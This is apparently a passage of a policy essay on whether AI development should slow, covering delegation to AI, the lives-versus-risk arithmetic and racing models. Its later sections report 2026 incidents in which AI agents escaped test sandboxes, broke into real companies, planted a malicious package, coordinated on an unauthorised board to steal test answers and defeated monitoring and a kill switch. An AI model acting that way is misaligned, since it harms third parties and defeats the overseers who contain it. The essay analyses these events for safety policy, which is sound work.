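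The idea of hyperstition is also hard to reconcile with Land's claim that it is too late to do anything. If people's belief in acceleration helps to cause it, they can weaken it by believing something else, and those who announce that nobody can stop AI help to cause it too. Land could answer that capitalism will keep producing the belief because the belief is profitable. It may well be profitable for investors in AI, but voters and governments don't all share their interests.

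### Handing decisions to AI

If people are too slow to govern a fast-changing world, they could let faster machines govern it. Leaders of AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare such systems to self-driving cars and say people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer. Ball told Mills that many people in AI safety expect a handover, though not all welcome it.

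Executives at rival companies had already begun to speak against ceding control to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said that giving up all control of the future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch".

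Dario Amodei answered Mills's report the day it appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he thought would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

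Amodei's earlier statements are mixed. In February, as Mills recounts, he said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety depended on them. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even where AI would decide better. These views are consistent if the first was about tasks and the second about government, but he didn't always make that distinction clear.

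The comparison with cars supports handing over some tasks. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, so counting crashes shows who drives better. People agree less about what a government should achieve. No similar count can show whether a country should raise its pension age, because people disagree about how much the young owe the old. A superintelligent adviser could predict the effects of each choice, but voters would still have to decide which effects they preferred.

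Time pressure can unintentionally blur Amodei's distinction. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. She is formally in control but mostly approves decisions she has no time to examine. Competition adds to the pressure. Mills notes that Amodei has said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, which is the same problem Virilio raised. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is going on. Elections could continue even if people understood too little to deliberate about the issues.

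The hardest case for the companies is AI that builds better AI. According to The Straits Times, Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on it and said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's model, to build its successors without people. He did not say where the limit should be. Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. The engineers' control depends partly on how many of those contributions they had time to read.

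## Does delaying AI cost lives?

Many accelerationists' main moral objection to caution is that patients must wait for cures an AI system might have helped to find while engineers check its code. Andreessen states this objection most harshly. He writes in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI would have prevented them but was stopped from existing.

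The factual claim can be true even if delay isn't murder, and part of it clearly is true. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If self-driving cars could prevent half of those deaths, introducing them a year late would mean about 600,000 more deaths. But the claim is too strong when it covers "any" deceleration. Slowing down software that writes advertisements kills no one, and slowing down a model that could help a terrorist design a virus may save lives. A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people did, but that matters less now because medical researchers use many of the same general-purpose models that critics want to slow down.

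### Killing and failing to save

Murder normally means killing someone deliberately. A legislator who votes to postpone an AI model does not want patients to die, and it is disease that kills them. Most people think it much worse to kill a stranger than to fail to save one, though some philosophers disagree. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people who can save a starving child abroad have as strong a duty to do so as if the child were drowning in front of them.

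Andreessen could agree with Singer, but he would then have to judge himself by the same standard. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000. The $25 million Andreessen gave to Leading the Future could have saved about 5,000 people at that rate, but hardly anyone would say he murdered them by donating it there instead.

A more plausible accusation is that governments stop other people from saving lives. Holding back a lifeguard is worse than merely staying on the beach, and a government that bans AI research resembles someone who holds her back. But if the lifeguard's boat has faulty steering and the water is full of swimmers, he may be right to make her repair it first. If she sets off anyway and runs people over, she has killed them. So the difference between killing and failing to save mostly favours caution, because developers who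 released a lethal AI would be killing people who had never agreed to the risk.

### The break-even point

If a death counts the same whatever its cause, a year's delay is justified when it lowers the risk of extinction enough to outweigh the lives lost to the delay. *All countries*, a table of United Nations estimates from the French demographic institute INED, gives a world population of 8.30 billion and 7.7 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) uses the same estimates and puts this year's deaths at 63.63 million, or about 174,000 a day.

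The assumption most favourable to Andreessen is that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 63.6 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.3 billion people. The first number is about 0.77% of the second, so the delay would prevent more deaths among people now alive than it would cause if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.77 percentage points, or about one in 130.

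If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a delay would lead to a tenth as many deaths, and the break-even point would be a tenth as high. The break-even point also falls if we count years of life instead of lives. The average person now alive would lose about 40 years to extinction. Someone saved by AI would gain fewer years than that, because many people who die are old and would later die of something else. The right-hand column uses a gain of 20 years.

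| Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay | Counting lives | Counting years of life |
|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.77 points | 0.38 points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.077 points | 0.038 points |

Twenty years is a rough guess, and it will become too high as populations age. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or over by the late 2050s, compared with 17 per cent in 1995. But if AI stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would lose as many future years by dying as a child would, and the break-even point would rise again to about 0.7 points.

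An accelerationist could fairly say that even 0.04 points is more than zero, and that cautious people should show that a delay would achieve it, since a delay saves nobody unless someone uses it to make AI safer. But the reductions required in the table are small. Someone who thinks that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk, should favour the delay in all four cases.

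### Counting people who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future births. Statistics Times expects 132.5 million births this year. A century of births at that rate would add about 13 billion people to the 8.3 billion already alive, and the highest figure in the table would fall from 0.77 to about 0.3.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning much further in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper. He estimated that if humanity could settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would prevent at least 100 trillion possible lives. He nevertheless concluded that safety should come before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving late would waste little of the opportunity, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He argued that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by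 one percentage point.

This conclusion holds only if people who may never exist have as much at stake as living patients. Many philosophers deny that they do, since a couple who decide not to have a child harm no one. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that those who care only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people can die while they wait.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

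Bostrom (2026) worked out that balance 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. He assumes people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he thinks it could lower their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them another 1,400 years on average.

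*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a case where the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 with it if they survived the launch. Launching would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

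Bostrom does not say that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and the calculation would be a poor reason to think so. It adds up everyone's years, so a launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each would also pass. The limit would fall from 97 to about 44 per cent if people valued each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient decides whether to risk her own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for 8.3 billion people.

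Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. If safety research reduces the danger steadily, the best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the number of years to wait. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once.
- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance. If the danger falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105.
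- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 per cent.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 per cent.

Under Bostrom's formula, if the danger falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch at once when it starts at 5 per cent, wait eight months when it starts at 20 per cent, and wait a little over nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. Slower progress on reducing the danger can be a reason to launch sooner. If the danger fell by only 1 per cent a year, launching at once would be best under the formula even at 50 per cent, because people would be dying while they waited for very little extra safety.

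These short delays depend heavily on m₀, the annual risk of death. Bostrom chose 2.5 per cent because people who faced that risk every year would live for another 40 years on average. But most people die late in life, and the UN's figures give a present death rate of 0.77 per cent, less than a third of the rate Bostrom uses for deaths during the wait. With 0.77 per cent in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, or about ten after allowing for the people now alive dying faster as they age. The highest risk at which an immediate launch is best also falls, from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Bostrom did advise readers not to fixate on his specific numbers.

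His more detailed models are less sensitive to this, and they support only part of the accelerationist position. He expects researchers to learn fastest about safety once they have a finished system to examine, so he would build one quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would base the length of the pause on safety tests. Andreessen's manifesto includes no such pause, and by its wording, pausing would be a form of murder.

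Bostrom also argues that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. He therefore thinks that a society which gives priority to the worst off should move faster. Someone who considers 70 years a full life would disagree, because an early launch would endanger young people who have not yet lived that long. Bostrom replies that old people often want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

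But age does not reliably predict opinion. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by its reasoning he has more to gain from faster AI development than most people. But he thinks the race to superintelligence may kill him before he reaches 65.

### Growth against extinction

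Economists have mostly asked how much danger people should accept to become richer. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep their gains. In the simplest version, they should run it until a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. Beyond that point, the 1 per cent risk of death outweighs the 10 per cent gain in consumption.

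Jones starts from a value of about six times yearly consumption. How quickly this rises to ten depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction while their consumption rises about 55-fold. If it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last, and they should switch the AI off after about four and a half years, by which time the risk they have taken is about 4 per cent.

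Growiec and Prettner are more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025). "P(doom)" is industry slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They compare annual economic growth of 1.75 per cent without such AI to 30 per cent with it, provided that the AI does not kill everyone on arrival. If future welfare is discounted at 3 per cent a year, people should accept a 45 per cent risk of extinction if their risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28 per cent if it is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent if it is 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic.

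The threshold drops so sharply because, when risk aversion is above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. The remaining gains may therefore be too small to justify any serious risk, depending on how close to the ceiling people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing, a figure that looks like a yearly income in dollars. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people that rich already have 99.5 per cent of the welfare they could ever have. If people instead consume 50 times that minimum level, which is roughly right for a rich country if the minimum is two dollars a day, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 per cent to about 9 per cent.

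Growiec and Prettner's other main conclusion holds up much better under this change. They calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1, people in the fast-growing economy would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. With the lower starting level, they would still give up about 75 per cent. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year quadruples in about five years, so giving up three-quarters of consumption for ever is no better than getting the same growth about five years late. Even people with fairly low risk aversion should therefore accept a delay of about five years if it would remove that risk.

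These results don't directly address Andreessen's claim, however, because he was writing about deaths and the economists mainly about money. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a patient's death makes no difference as long as humanity survives and consumes as much as before. They discuss an AI that lowers other risks, but only risks to the whole species, such as asteroids and nuclear war. They estimate that natural disasters alone would take at least a few hundred thousand years to end humanity. Ordinary causes, by contrast, kill about one person in 130 every year.

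Jones did consider an AI that also cures diseases, and Bostrom notes that this greatly increased the total risk people should accept. A tenth car is worth much less to its owner than the first, but 20 more years of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the previous 20. Bostrom assumes that extra years lose value slowly, with a risk aversion of 0.26. This assumption alone would lower his 97 per cent limit only to about 93 per cent.

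Bostrom's two papers and the economists' models therefore disagree mainly because they value different things. Someone who thinks AI will make people rich without extending their lives should accept little risk, unless extra money still matters a great deal to people who already have plenty, while someone who expects AI to give living people centuries of healthy life can reasonably accept much more, unless they also count future generations. Even Bostrom's 2026 paper, the most favourable to speed, supports waiting whenever the danger is substantial and safety research is reducing it quickly enough.

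### How much of the wait is for AI?

AI probably would not start saving people as soon as it arrived, although the break-even calculation assumed it would, because new drugs take years to test. One example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills about half of patients within three to five years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. On 9 September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if the trial goes well.

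Insilico had picked the molecule by early 2021, about 18 months after it identified the protein. If regulators approve the drug around 2030, testing will have taken about nine years. An AI that found the molecule instantly would have shortened the process by only about 18 months. Many people who have the disease today will die before they can get the drug, and a faster AI could not now get it to them unless doctors changed how they test medicines.

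The testing matters because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. That is encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

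Delaying AI can harm patients even when drug trials take years. If Insilico had found its molecule a year later, each later step would probably have been a year later too, and patients would have lost a year of treatment around 2030 rather than in 2021. A delay does much less harm if promising drugs are already waiting for money, hospitals and volunteers, because a new candidate would have to wait too. AI could also shorten the wait by predicting which drugs will fail. If two in ten drugs succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. This is probably the best medical argument for faster AI, but it depends on predictions about the human body that nobody can check without running some trials.

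Governments can shorten the wait for new medicines without better AI. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time. The process was still many years faster than usual, because governments paid for factories before the trial results were in and companies overlapped stages that they normally run one after another. An accelerationist who wants to save patients soon could campaign for more such measures, and many people who worry about superintelligence would support them too.

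The effect of a delay also depends on which AI a government delays. Rentosertib was already in human trials when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, so that pause would not have delayed it. A longer pause might delay later drugs if discovering them required stronger general models, but researchers could still use the models they had.

Many patients need treatments that already exist rather than new discoveries. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure most cases with antibiotics since the 1950s. Software that reads chest X-rays already helps find patients in places with few radiologists. Most of those who die need a diagnosis, a clinic they can reach and months of pills.

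## Does faster development make advanced AI more dangerous?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whether AI would be safer at the end of it. Cautious people expect it would be, because developers would have more time to test their models and learn from earlier failures. Many accelerationists think delay does little for safety, or even makes AI more dangerous. AI laboratories published a great deal about their own failures in 2026, which allows a partial check on both views.

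### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to look for dangers in its new reasoning model, o3. Two years earlier, testers had spent about six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. METR, which had three weeks with o3, warned that the model could probably do more than its short tests had shown. OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated many of its tests. That is a fair answer for known dangers, but people still have to devise tests for unknown ones.

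Extra time also doesn't help if nobody acts on what the testers notice. Nine days after releasing o3, OpenAI updated another model, GPT-4o, which then began to flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that the updated model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements and a small user trial looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

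Faster development can leave developers too little time to understand one model's failure before they build the next. A company that needs five months to trace the cause of a failure can apply the lesson to its next model if it releases one every six months. If it releases one every two months, two more models will come out before it finds the cause.

### Racing to the precipice

Developers may know all this and still hurry because their rivals do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this pressure. It works as follows:

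- Several teams, n in all, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill that lies at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
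- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, because dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score.

Armstrong and his colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own, so all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a win by an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which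 lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is unskilled has little chance of winning without taking risks. When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but it drops its precautions until the runner-up no longer wants to compete. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With µ set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

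| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

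Today's laboratories are closest to the right-hand column, since published test results show roughly how capable everyone's models are. The race model covers knowledge of teams' skill but not whether teams can check each other's precautions, so it doesn't imply that laboratories should keep their safety work secret. If teams could check, they might agree to keep safety above the equilibrium level, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest for especially dangerous races.

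The model also casts doubt on the common argument that the United States should hurry because of competition with China. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes Donald Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump said others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China, and he intended to keep it ahead. In the model, a leader far ahead can take more precautions than one with a rival just behind. If Trump is right about the lead, competition with China is a weaker reason to hurry, although American companies are still in a close race with each other.

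The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The model also does not represent time, so no team learns anything about safety by waiting. It therefore shows why rivals cut corners on safety, but not whether speed is dangerous in itself. In this model, a developer without rivals could go as fast as it liked and still choose complete safety.

### How speed could make AI safer

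Accelerationists reply that better AI is a safety tool. Anthropic used one version of Claude to search for misbehaviour by other versions. A computer scan first flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million records of model activity, and Claude then reviewed those. At one minute per record, the review would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

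This is a good reason to use the strongest existing models for safety work, but a weaker reason to train stronger ones quickly. The next model will speed up safety researchers, but it will also speed up the people building its successor, and it may be more dangerous. The help that models give with safety is also imperfect. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident because the monitor treated as true the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation.

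A different argument is that some problems appear only in real systems. The incidents of 2026 support this, because models behaved in ways that Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed. But the incidents happened during testing, so developers can find at least some of these problems without first releasing a model to millions of people. Learning from real use also works only while the damage is small enough to recover from.

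Some people fear that a pause would let computing power pile up. If developers may not train larger models but chipmakers keep working, the first model after the pause could be far more powerful than the last one before it, with no intermediate models for developers to learn from. The computing power behind the largest models has grown roughly fourfold a year, so a two-year pause could allow a sixteenfold jump, while a two-week pause would allow an increase of only about 5 per cent. The concern therefore matters mainly for long pauses. A government could reduce the jump by limiting new chips and data centres during the pause, or by requiring developers to resume in steps. If each new model could use at most twice the computing power of the last, developers would need four steps to reach a sixteenfold increase.

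The hardest argument to answer is that a careful developer who slows down may lose to a careless one. Suppose a careful company has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does. If its rival finishes first, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The total risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 per cent. If the careful company slows down, it halves its own risk to 5 per cent, but its chance of finishing first falls to 40 per cent, and the total risk rises to 32 per cent.

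Slowing down could still be right if the careful company's example persuaded its rival to take more care too. In this case, the rival's risk would have to fall from 50 to below 40 per cent. How far the careful company falls behind also matters. At METR's latest doubling time, a laboratory that stopped completely for two weeks would fall about 9 per cent behind in the length of task its models can handle, which is rarely enough to lose a race. The argument for racing is also open to abuse, because every company can believe that it is the careful one. If they all do, they will all race, thinking they are protecting the world from each other.

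### The climb to Armageddon

Three philosophers have argued that safety work itself could make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not save her, so a kind onlooker should refuse. A fall now will break a few bones, and a fall later may kill her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

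1. AI will fail at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse, so they should not provide the safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is extremely hard to reach while damage needs no precision, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. Others would limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues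 object that safeguards of this kind have the same weaknesses and may encourage people to take greater risks.

The remaining reply, which they call holism, is that people should count all the failures and not just the first. They illustrate it with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village would make the first successful attack a bigger one, yet anyone who could save it obviously should. They grant this if the later attacks will happen regardless, but point out that losing the village might alarm the town into protecting itself.

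So the argument depends on whether an early disaster would stop AI from advancing further. For example, suppose AI passes through five stages, and a failure does 1 unit of damage at the first stage, 10 at the second and so on up to 10,000 at the fifth. The table gives the expected damage.

| Chance of failure at each stage | Development ends after the first failure | Development continues regardless |
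|---|---|---|
| 50% | 391 | 5,556 |
| 10% | 738 | 1,111 |
| 1% | 107 | 111 |

If the first failure ends development, cutting the chance of failure from 50 to 10 per cent nearly doubles the expected damage, much as the philosophers argue. Safeguards then bring expected damage below its level at 50 per cent only if they cut the chance of failure to less than about 4 per cent. If developers carry on after a failure, better safeguards always reduce expected damage.

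Developers resumed work after the incidents of 2026, usually within weeks. But those incidents killed nobody, and a disaster with 10,000 deaths might well stop development for good. The argument is therefore a useful warning about safeguards that hide small failures without making large ones much less likely. It gives accelerationists little support, because anyone who is sure that AI development will end in disaster should want it to stop. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

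### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed evidence about such failures, an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had asked the models to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

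Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 kept reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it.

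More time would have prevented some of this, but not all. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Somebody could have checked the connection in an afternoon, so this was carelessness more than haste. The models' readiness to attack is a harder problem. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how severe it was, because the company had never run a test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. Another month of the old tests would probably have found nothing new.

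The behaviour was also rare. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 such tests before releasing a model would have a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

The delay in reading the results did more harm. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The records existed, but nobody had searched them properly. If Anthropic had noticed the break-in in January, it could have closed the connection before the later models used it.

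In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An accelerationist could take this as a sign that progress makes models safer. Anthropic thinks additional alignment training explains part of the improvement, so the credit may belong to safety work rather than speed. It also warns that models may behave differently on real systems.

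### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had a larger incident in July. Its models were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have been isolated. They found an unknown flaw in a shared software tool, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined in.

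*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board a month earlier, and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. On-call staff later decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

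On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training through rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It cited the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, could be dangerously good at hacking. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing with tools, at least for models as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

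The gap in monitoring is the best evidence here that haste caused harm. Monitoring every run costs money and slows research, so a company in a close race has a reason to put it off. But OpenAI has not said that it delayed monitoring because of competition. Anthropic first responded that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than a month later, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

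OpenAI's new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that translates website names into addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on government websites over the summer, so some early reports linked the two.

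OpenAI changed more after this pause than after the first. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company set its strongest models to attack the new arrangements. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. By November the company could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety before they continue a frontier training run.

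The pauses gave engineers time to find and repair real weaknesses, as advocates of delay would predict. They also lend some support to accelerationists, because OpenAI used powerful models to find many of these weaknesses and needed about 11 days rather than years. But during the August pause, engineers missed a gap that an agent found in September. Time alone was not enough, because engineers also had to test the assumption that the network was closed.

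### Why nobody can settle it by comparison

These cases show how particular failures happened, but not how dangerous fast development is in general. To measure that, researchers would have to compare laboratories that differed only in speed. The few leading laboratories also differ in staff, computing power, models and safety methods. Each builds a given model only once, so nobody can see how Mythos 5 would have turned out with another six months of work.

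Counting incidents would also mislead. A laboratory that searches 481 million records will find more misbehaviour than one that searches none, so the more careful laboratory will look worse. Models also became more capable while companies were hurrying, so it is difficult to separate the effects of speed and capability. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that its first three incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". No AI has caused a disaster on the scale that the most worried people fear, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one would happen.

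A company could run a smaller experiment by giving one group of testers two weeks with a model and an equally skilled group eight weeks, then counting the serious flaws each group found. This would show how much extra testing time helps, but not how racing affects a company's decisions. Without such trials, both sides rely mostly on their views of how speed affects risk. Anthropic cites its incidents as one reason to pace AI development, but by its own account a closed connection would have prevented them all. Its better reason is that nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably predict a model's behaviour in use, and learning how will take research.

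### Speeding up the defences

Some people would rather change the order in which technologies arrive than the overall pace. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach now often called differential development. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc is the best-known version. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin thinks that societies are freer and safer where defending is easier than attacking. He wants faster work on vaccines, germ-removing air filters and ultraviolet lamps, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true.

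In cybersecurity, a short delay in the general release of an AI system can be valuable, provided that defenders use it to repair flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders want the same ability so that they can repair the flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders could have the advantage, and proposes equipping them before attackers get similar tools. If defenders repaired half of the remaining flaws each month, a one-month head start would leave half of them open, and four months would leave about 6 per cent.

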